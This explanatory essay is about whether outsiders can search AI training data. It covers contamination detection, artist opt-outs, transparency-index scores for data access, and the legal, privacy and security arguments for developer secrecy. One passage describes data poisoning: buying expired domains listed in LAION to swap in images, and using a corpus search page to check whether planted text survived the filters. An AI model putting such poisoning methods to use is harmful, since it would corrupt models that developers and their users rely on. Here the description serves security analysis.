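When an exact search finds nothing, it shows only that one string is missing from one version of one corpus. The corpus may still contain the same content in different words. Yoneda and colleagues measured part of what exact search misses, using 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They searched FineWeb-Edu for every run of ten tokens in each question and flagged the question if at least 80% of the runs had a match. Exact search flagged 338 questions. SoftMatcha 2, which also matches similar words, flagged another 36.

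The team read all 36 and judged 29 to be real contamination. In 18 of those, the wording differed slightly, for example by a comma. In the other 11, the numbers had changed. One benchmark problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus had the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. Training on that text would expose a model to the method for solving the benchmark problem, but not to its answer.

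If all the exact matches were genuine, exact search missed about 8% of the contaminated questions that the two methods found between them. The real share it missed is probably higher, because SoftMatcha 2 would also miss a question rewritten from scratch.

Both methods fail on translated text. A model could learn the novel's plot from a French edition, or from reviews and summaries, even though a search for any sentence of the English original finds nothing.

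Infini-gram can also miss text because it matches whole tokens. A tokeniser may split the same letters differently depending on what comes before them, such as a space or a bracket, so a query can return zero matches even though the letters are in the corpus.

The index may also hold a different version of the data from the one the model trained on. If a developer filters a corpus after someone has indexed it, the search will find passages that the model never trained on. The search will miss passages if the index holds a cleaned version and the model trained on an earlier one. RedPajama is an outside attempt to reproduce the private training data of Meta's LLaMA, so a sentence missing from RedPajama may well have been in LLaMA's data.

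Searches can also miss data from later stages of training, which matters more than its size suggests. The final stage of training for the largest OLMo 2 model used 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total. When Liu and colleagues gave an OLMo model a problem from AIME 2024, OLMoTrace matched a line of the model's calculation to a document in that small part of the data, which a search of only the pretraining corpus would have missed.

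A search that finds nothing is most informative when the index covers every stage of training and is built from the exact version of the data the developer used, as OLMoTrace's is. If the man looking for his forum post searched such an index for several phrases he remembers and found none of them, he could be fairly confident that the training data didn't contain the post word for word. He still couldn't rule out that it contained someone's retelling of his divorce in other words.

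### What a match lets a person do

Researchers can act on a match fairly easily. Elazar and colleagues recommend leaving out contaminated tests when evaluating a model already trained on the corpus, and removing the test questions from the data before training a new model. Dolma's builders used the team's early findings to find faults in how they removed duplicates from Dolma, another open corpus.

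Individuals have fewer options. Lapine could have asked LAION to delete the links to her photographs, but The Decoder wrote that she had little chance of success, because LAION only handled such requests if the entry also contained identifying details such as a name or an address. Deleting the links also would not have changed the models already trained on the photographs.

Spawning also let artists mark their images on Have I Been Trained as off limits for training. In December 2022 it announced that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, would respect these opt-outs in Stable Diffusion 3, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*. By March 2023 the opt-outs covered about 80 million works. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), just over 40,000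 came through the search tool and more than 79 million through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock.

People who searched for their own work thus accounted for about one opt-out in 2,000. The process was slow for them because Spawning reviewed each claim by hand and had no tool ready for removing many images at once, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. The platforms, by contrast, excluded some images by default. Together, the opt-outs covered about 3% of the images in the LAION dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Some artists objected to the opt-out system, arguing that companies should ask before using their work.

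Stability AI probably honoured the opt-outs, but there is little evidence. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that it would honour them in upcoming releases. In early 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* announced that Stability AI had removed the opted-out images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. Spawning had worked with Stability AI on the removal, so it was in a position to know, but it also had an interest in reporting success. An artist would need a list of the remaining images to check that hers were gone, and the announcement did not include one.

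## Who offers access, and why most developers do not

Most developers of widely used AI models give outsiders no way to search or read their training data. In three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, only four models have received a point for data access.

| Edition | Points earned for data access | Who earned them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 of 20 (20%) | BigScience and Hugging Face for BLOOMZ (2); Stability AI for Stable Diffusion 2 (2) |
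| May 2024 | 2 of 28 (7%) | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow for StarCoder (2) |
| December 2025 | 1 of 13 (8%), under the revised rule | IBM for Granite (1) |

### What the scores show

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reported in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average overall score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 in about six months. Data access was the only area that did not improve. They attributed its decline to legal risk, since a company could be liable if its data contained copyrighted, private or illegal material.

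The decline came entirely from the team scoring different models. In 2023 the points went to BLOOMZ, a version of BigScience's BLOOM, and to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. The next year the team scored Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, on the code-writing model StarCoder instead of BLOOMZ, and StarCoder also earned both points. But the team scored Stability AI on Stable Video Diffusion instead of Stable Diffusion 2, and Stable Video Diffusion earned neither.

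The list also grew from 10 developers to 14. Neither the six developers that joined nor the two that left had earned any access points. If Stability AI had kept its two points, the score would have been 4 of 28, or 14%. The longer list therefore accounts for about 6 of the 13 percentage points lost, and Stability AI's change of model accounts for the other 7. Legal risk may still explain why Stability AI earned nothing for its newer model, or why none of the newcomers opened its data.

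The sample changed again in 2025, when Wan and colleagues scored only companies, which ruled out non-profit and academic developers. Stability AI did not respond to their invitation. As a result, the list included none of the developers that had earned access points before. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. All nine scored zero for data access in 2024, and only IBM earned the point in 2025, under a rule that an audit can satisfy. The scores can't show whether access has become rarer, but 12 of the 13 companies scored in 2025 got no credit for letting an independent outsider see their data.

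A developer can release a model for download without releasing its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all let people download their main models, but of the five points for describing or sharing training data, each earned only the one for disclosing the data's size. AI21, which also offers its model for download and had the third-highest overall score, earned none of the five.

In July 2026 the Index's home page, by Bommasani and colleagues, still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's compulsory summaries to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. That seems likely for indicators about the size and sources of data, but a summary does not provide access to the data itself. Google (2026) published one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes at least eight models.

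### What IBM's disclosures make searchable

IBM publishes a list of Granite's training data sources, and outsiders can search some of that data without IBM's help. IBM names the five largest public sources as FineWeb, DCLM-baseline, its own web crawls, StarCoder's training data and a collection called GitHub Clean. The novelist can search DCLM-baseline with Infini-gram mini.

A match there would not prove that Granite learned from her book, because IBM filters pages before training. It removes duplicates, text it considers low in quality, and pages from sites it has blocklisted for pirated or harmful content, so its filters should catch a pirated copy of a novel. Finding no match would prove even less, because the search leaves out IBM's own crawls and the data it licenses from OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale.

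IBM has also published the recipe for GneissWeb, its filtered version of Common Crawl, so that others can recreate it. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company later gave the recipe to the Linux Foundation, and Common Crawl published GneissWeb's annotations. A research group could use the recipe and annotations to build an index much closer to Granite's training data than a raw Common Crawl snapshot, though it would still lack the licensed data.

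### Developers that let the public search

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offers the most access. In 2023 it released Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, books and other sources. It trained the first OLMo models on this corpus. Anyone can download Dolma, and people can ask the institute to remove their personal data. The institute has also published the data for later models. Dolma 3, which came out with Olmo 3 in November 2025, supplied about 6 trillion tokens for pretraining. People can search the data with Infini-gram and OLMoTrace.

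BigScience let anyone use the ROOTS Search Tool, but researchers who wanted the files had to request access and accept the project's ethical charter. This arrangement suited a corpus that volunteers had assembled from hundreds of sources with different licences. The search page also needed someone to maintain it, and it has since stopped working.

BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, trained StarCoder on code from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from the website GitHub. It offered a text search of the training data so that programmers could check whether the model had copied its output from somebody's work. A second page, "Am I in The Stack?", let programmers enter their GitHub username to see which of their projects the collection contained, and ask BigCode to leave them out of later versions. For most people, searching by name is better than searching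 by phrase because they don't have to guess which phrase to try. It works for code because GitHub records who owns each project, but most web pages have no such record.

These developers don't depend on selling a model, so they have less to lose from openness, which also lets other researchers check and reuse their work. Most commercial developers have not followed them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can't build a complete index for a model without knowing what it was trained on. Mozilla also praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. That model's data could be made fully searchable, but the index that researchers built for Apertus, the Swiss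 model described earlier, has no public page.

### Searching without the developer's help

The novelist's easiest option may be the search page that *The Atlantic* published in September 2023 for Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that formed part of The Pile. The journalist Alex Reisner had identified about 183,000 of the titles, and an author could type in her name to see which of her books were among them. Meta had named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first LLaMA model, so a match was good evidence that the book was in that model's training data.

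In March 2025 the magazine added a page for Library Genesis, a much larger pirate library with millions of books and research papers. Court filings had shown that Meta employees downloaded material from it. A match on this page proves less, because the page searches a catalogue of the library and cannot show which files a company took or used for training. Both pages search only titles and authors, so users can look up a book but not a passage.

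Lawsuits can give outsiders access to data that companies refuse to publish. In a case that authors brought against OpenAI in California, a protocol from September 2024 let the authors' representatives examine training data on a secured computer without internet access at the company's San Francisco office. In a separate case, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines on which to search. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their work in November 2024.

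Inspection of this kind reveals more than any public search page, but it is available only to people who can afford to sue or who belong to a group that sues. Confidentiality rules also stop the inspectors from making their findings public, so the inspection doesn't help the man with the forum post.

Litigation has nevertheless produced at least one public search page. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement's administrators put a searchable list of about 480,000 books online so that authors and publishers could claim their share. The list covers books that Anthropic downloaded and that met the settlement's conditions, such as copyright registration, but it doesn't show which ones a model learned from.

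### The legal case for secrecy

Both Bommasani and colleagues and Wan and colleagues emphasise legal liability as a reason developers withhold access. The argument is that a corpus gathered from the web contains material the developer had no permission to copy, that a search page would help the owners find it, and that some of them would sue and win.

The first two are clearly true, at least for the large web corpora that outsiders have examined. The third is uncertain. In the Anthropic case, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A search page could therefore be very expensive for a company that used pirated sources, but much less so for one that bought its books. Even a company that did nothing wrong would have to answer weak claims, because many people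 would take a match as proof that a model had copied their work.

Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits either. Anthropic had no public search page, but the authors who sued it already knew about Books3, and they learned about the larger pirate libraries after suing. Secrecy probably does reduce the number of people who know they might have a claim. That gives companies a strong motive to withhold their data, but it is a poor argument that withholding benefits the public, because some of the people who remain unaware have valid claims.

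Short excerpts and rate limits can prevent people from using a search page to read whole works for free, which answers the objection that the page would itself infringe copyright. They don't reduce liability for the original copying, because one matching sentence may be enough for an author to consult a lawyer. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting companies that open their data, though authors would reasonably object to losing legal claims in exchange for search access.

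### Trade secrets and security

Companies also argue that their choice and mixture of data give them an advantage over competitors. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic declined to disclose information on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, calling it "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Developers do spend heavily on preparing data. IBM estimated that data processing accounted for $4 million of the $10 million it spent on one of its Granite models.

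A single search reveals almost nothing about the mixture, but a rival could run thousands. It could look up phrases typical of court judgments, medical journals or programming forums and estimate each source's share from the number of matches. Hiding the totals and limiting each visitor to a few dozen queries a day would make this slow and unreliable. The novelist would lose little, since she only needs to know whether her sentence is there.

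IBM's example shows that a company can publish its main sources and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same, because they compete to have the most capable model. The commercial value of secrecy evidently depends on who a company's customers are. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and it advertises the origin of its data to customers who worry about being sued. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the others on openness about how they build their models.

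Google gives a different reason, stating in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that detailed reporting could "facilitate data poisoning and privacy-related attacks". In data poisoning, an attacker plants text or images where a developer will collect them, to change how the model behaves.

LAION's image datasets illustrate this risk. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web addresses on a dataset's list and replace the pictures there. For about $60, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. A developer that downloaded the dataset afterwards would have received the new pictures.

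That attack needs a list of links that developers will use again. A search page for a corpus the developer has already stored is safer, because nobody can alter the copy. An attacker who planted text earlier could still use the page to check whether it survived the filters, and the developer will probably use similar filters next time. The developer could make this feedback less useful by waiting until months after training to open the page, and harder to get by vetting visitors. Google could do either without keeping the data secret from everyone.

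### Privacy and cost

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because a search that helps one person can harm another. If a man searches for his name and the word "divorce", he may find his old post, but his employer can run the same search.

Some defenders of access reply that the text was already public. That is a good answer while the original page is still online and ordinary search engines can find it. It fails if the person who wrote the post has deleted it, because the corpus keeps the page as it was when a crawler copied it, and a public search tool could bring the post back.

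Redaction helps with details that have a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. It can't remove every sensitive story without removing most writing about people. If the developer also masks names, the man can no longer search for his own. It would be better to let anyone search for long phrases but require proof of identity for searches by name. This would take more work to run, and people would have to give the developer more personal data to find out what it already has.

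Vetted access avoids much of this trouble. A developer could admit researchers and regulators who agree to rules on what they may copy or publish, and log their searches. The researchers and regulators could measure how much personal data a corpus contains without exposing that data to everyone. But individuals would have to rely on someone with access taking an interest in their question.

Cost is the weakest argument against a large company offering access. At seven bytes per token, an infini-gram index of the 12 trillion tokens behind a recent Granite model would take up 84 terabytes. If fast storage cost $100 per terabyte per month, storing the index would cost about $100,000 a year, or 1% of what IBM spent on the earlier Granite model. Staff would cost more, especially if thousands of people asked for corrections and removals. Even the storage is a serious expense for volunteers.

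### What happened to LAION-5B

People on both sides of this dispute cite LAION-5B. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained more than 3,200 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. He had compared images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and child protection specialists helped verify the results. LAION withdrew the dataset at once.

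Supporters of access point out that Thiel could check LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Companies with private image collections may have the same problem, and no outsider would know. Opponents reply that LAION had been giving the links to anyone who wanted them, and that withdrawing the dataset didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Both points are correct, but they concern different kinds of access. Thiel needed to run specialised software over the dataset, and he worked with organisations that could handle illegal images lawfully. A developer could give such a researcher supervised access without publishing any links. But the developer would have to agree to an inspection that might expose it to prosecution, whereas Thiel did not need LAION's permission.

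LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links (about one in every 2.6 million) that matched lists from child protection organisations. The original was still offline in February 2024, when developers submitted their answers for the second edition of the Index. Stable Diffusion 2 might therefore have lost its access points even if the team had scored it again.

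The repair did not bring back easy public search. LAION's image search page had also gone offline, and Have I Been Trained was under maintenance in April 2026. Researchers can work with the cleaned dataset, but an artist looking for her pictures would probably need someone to build a new index.
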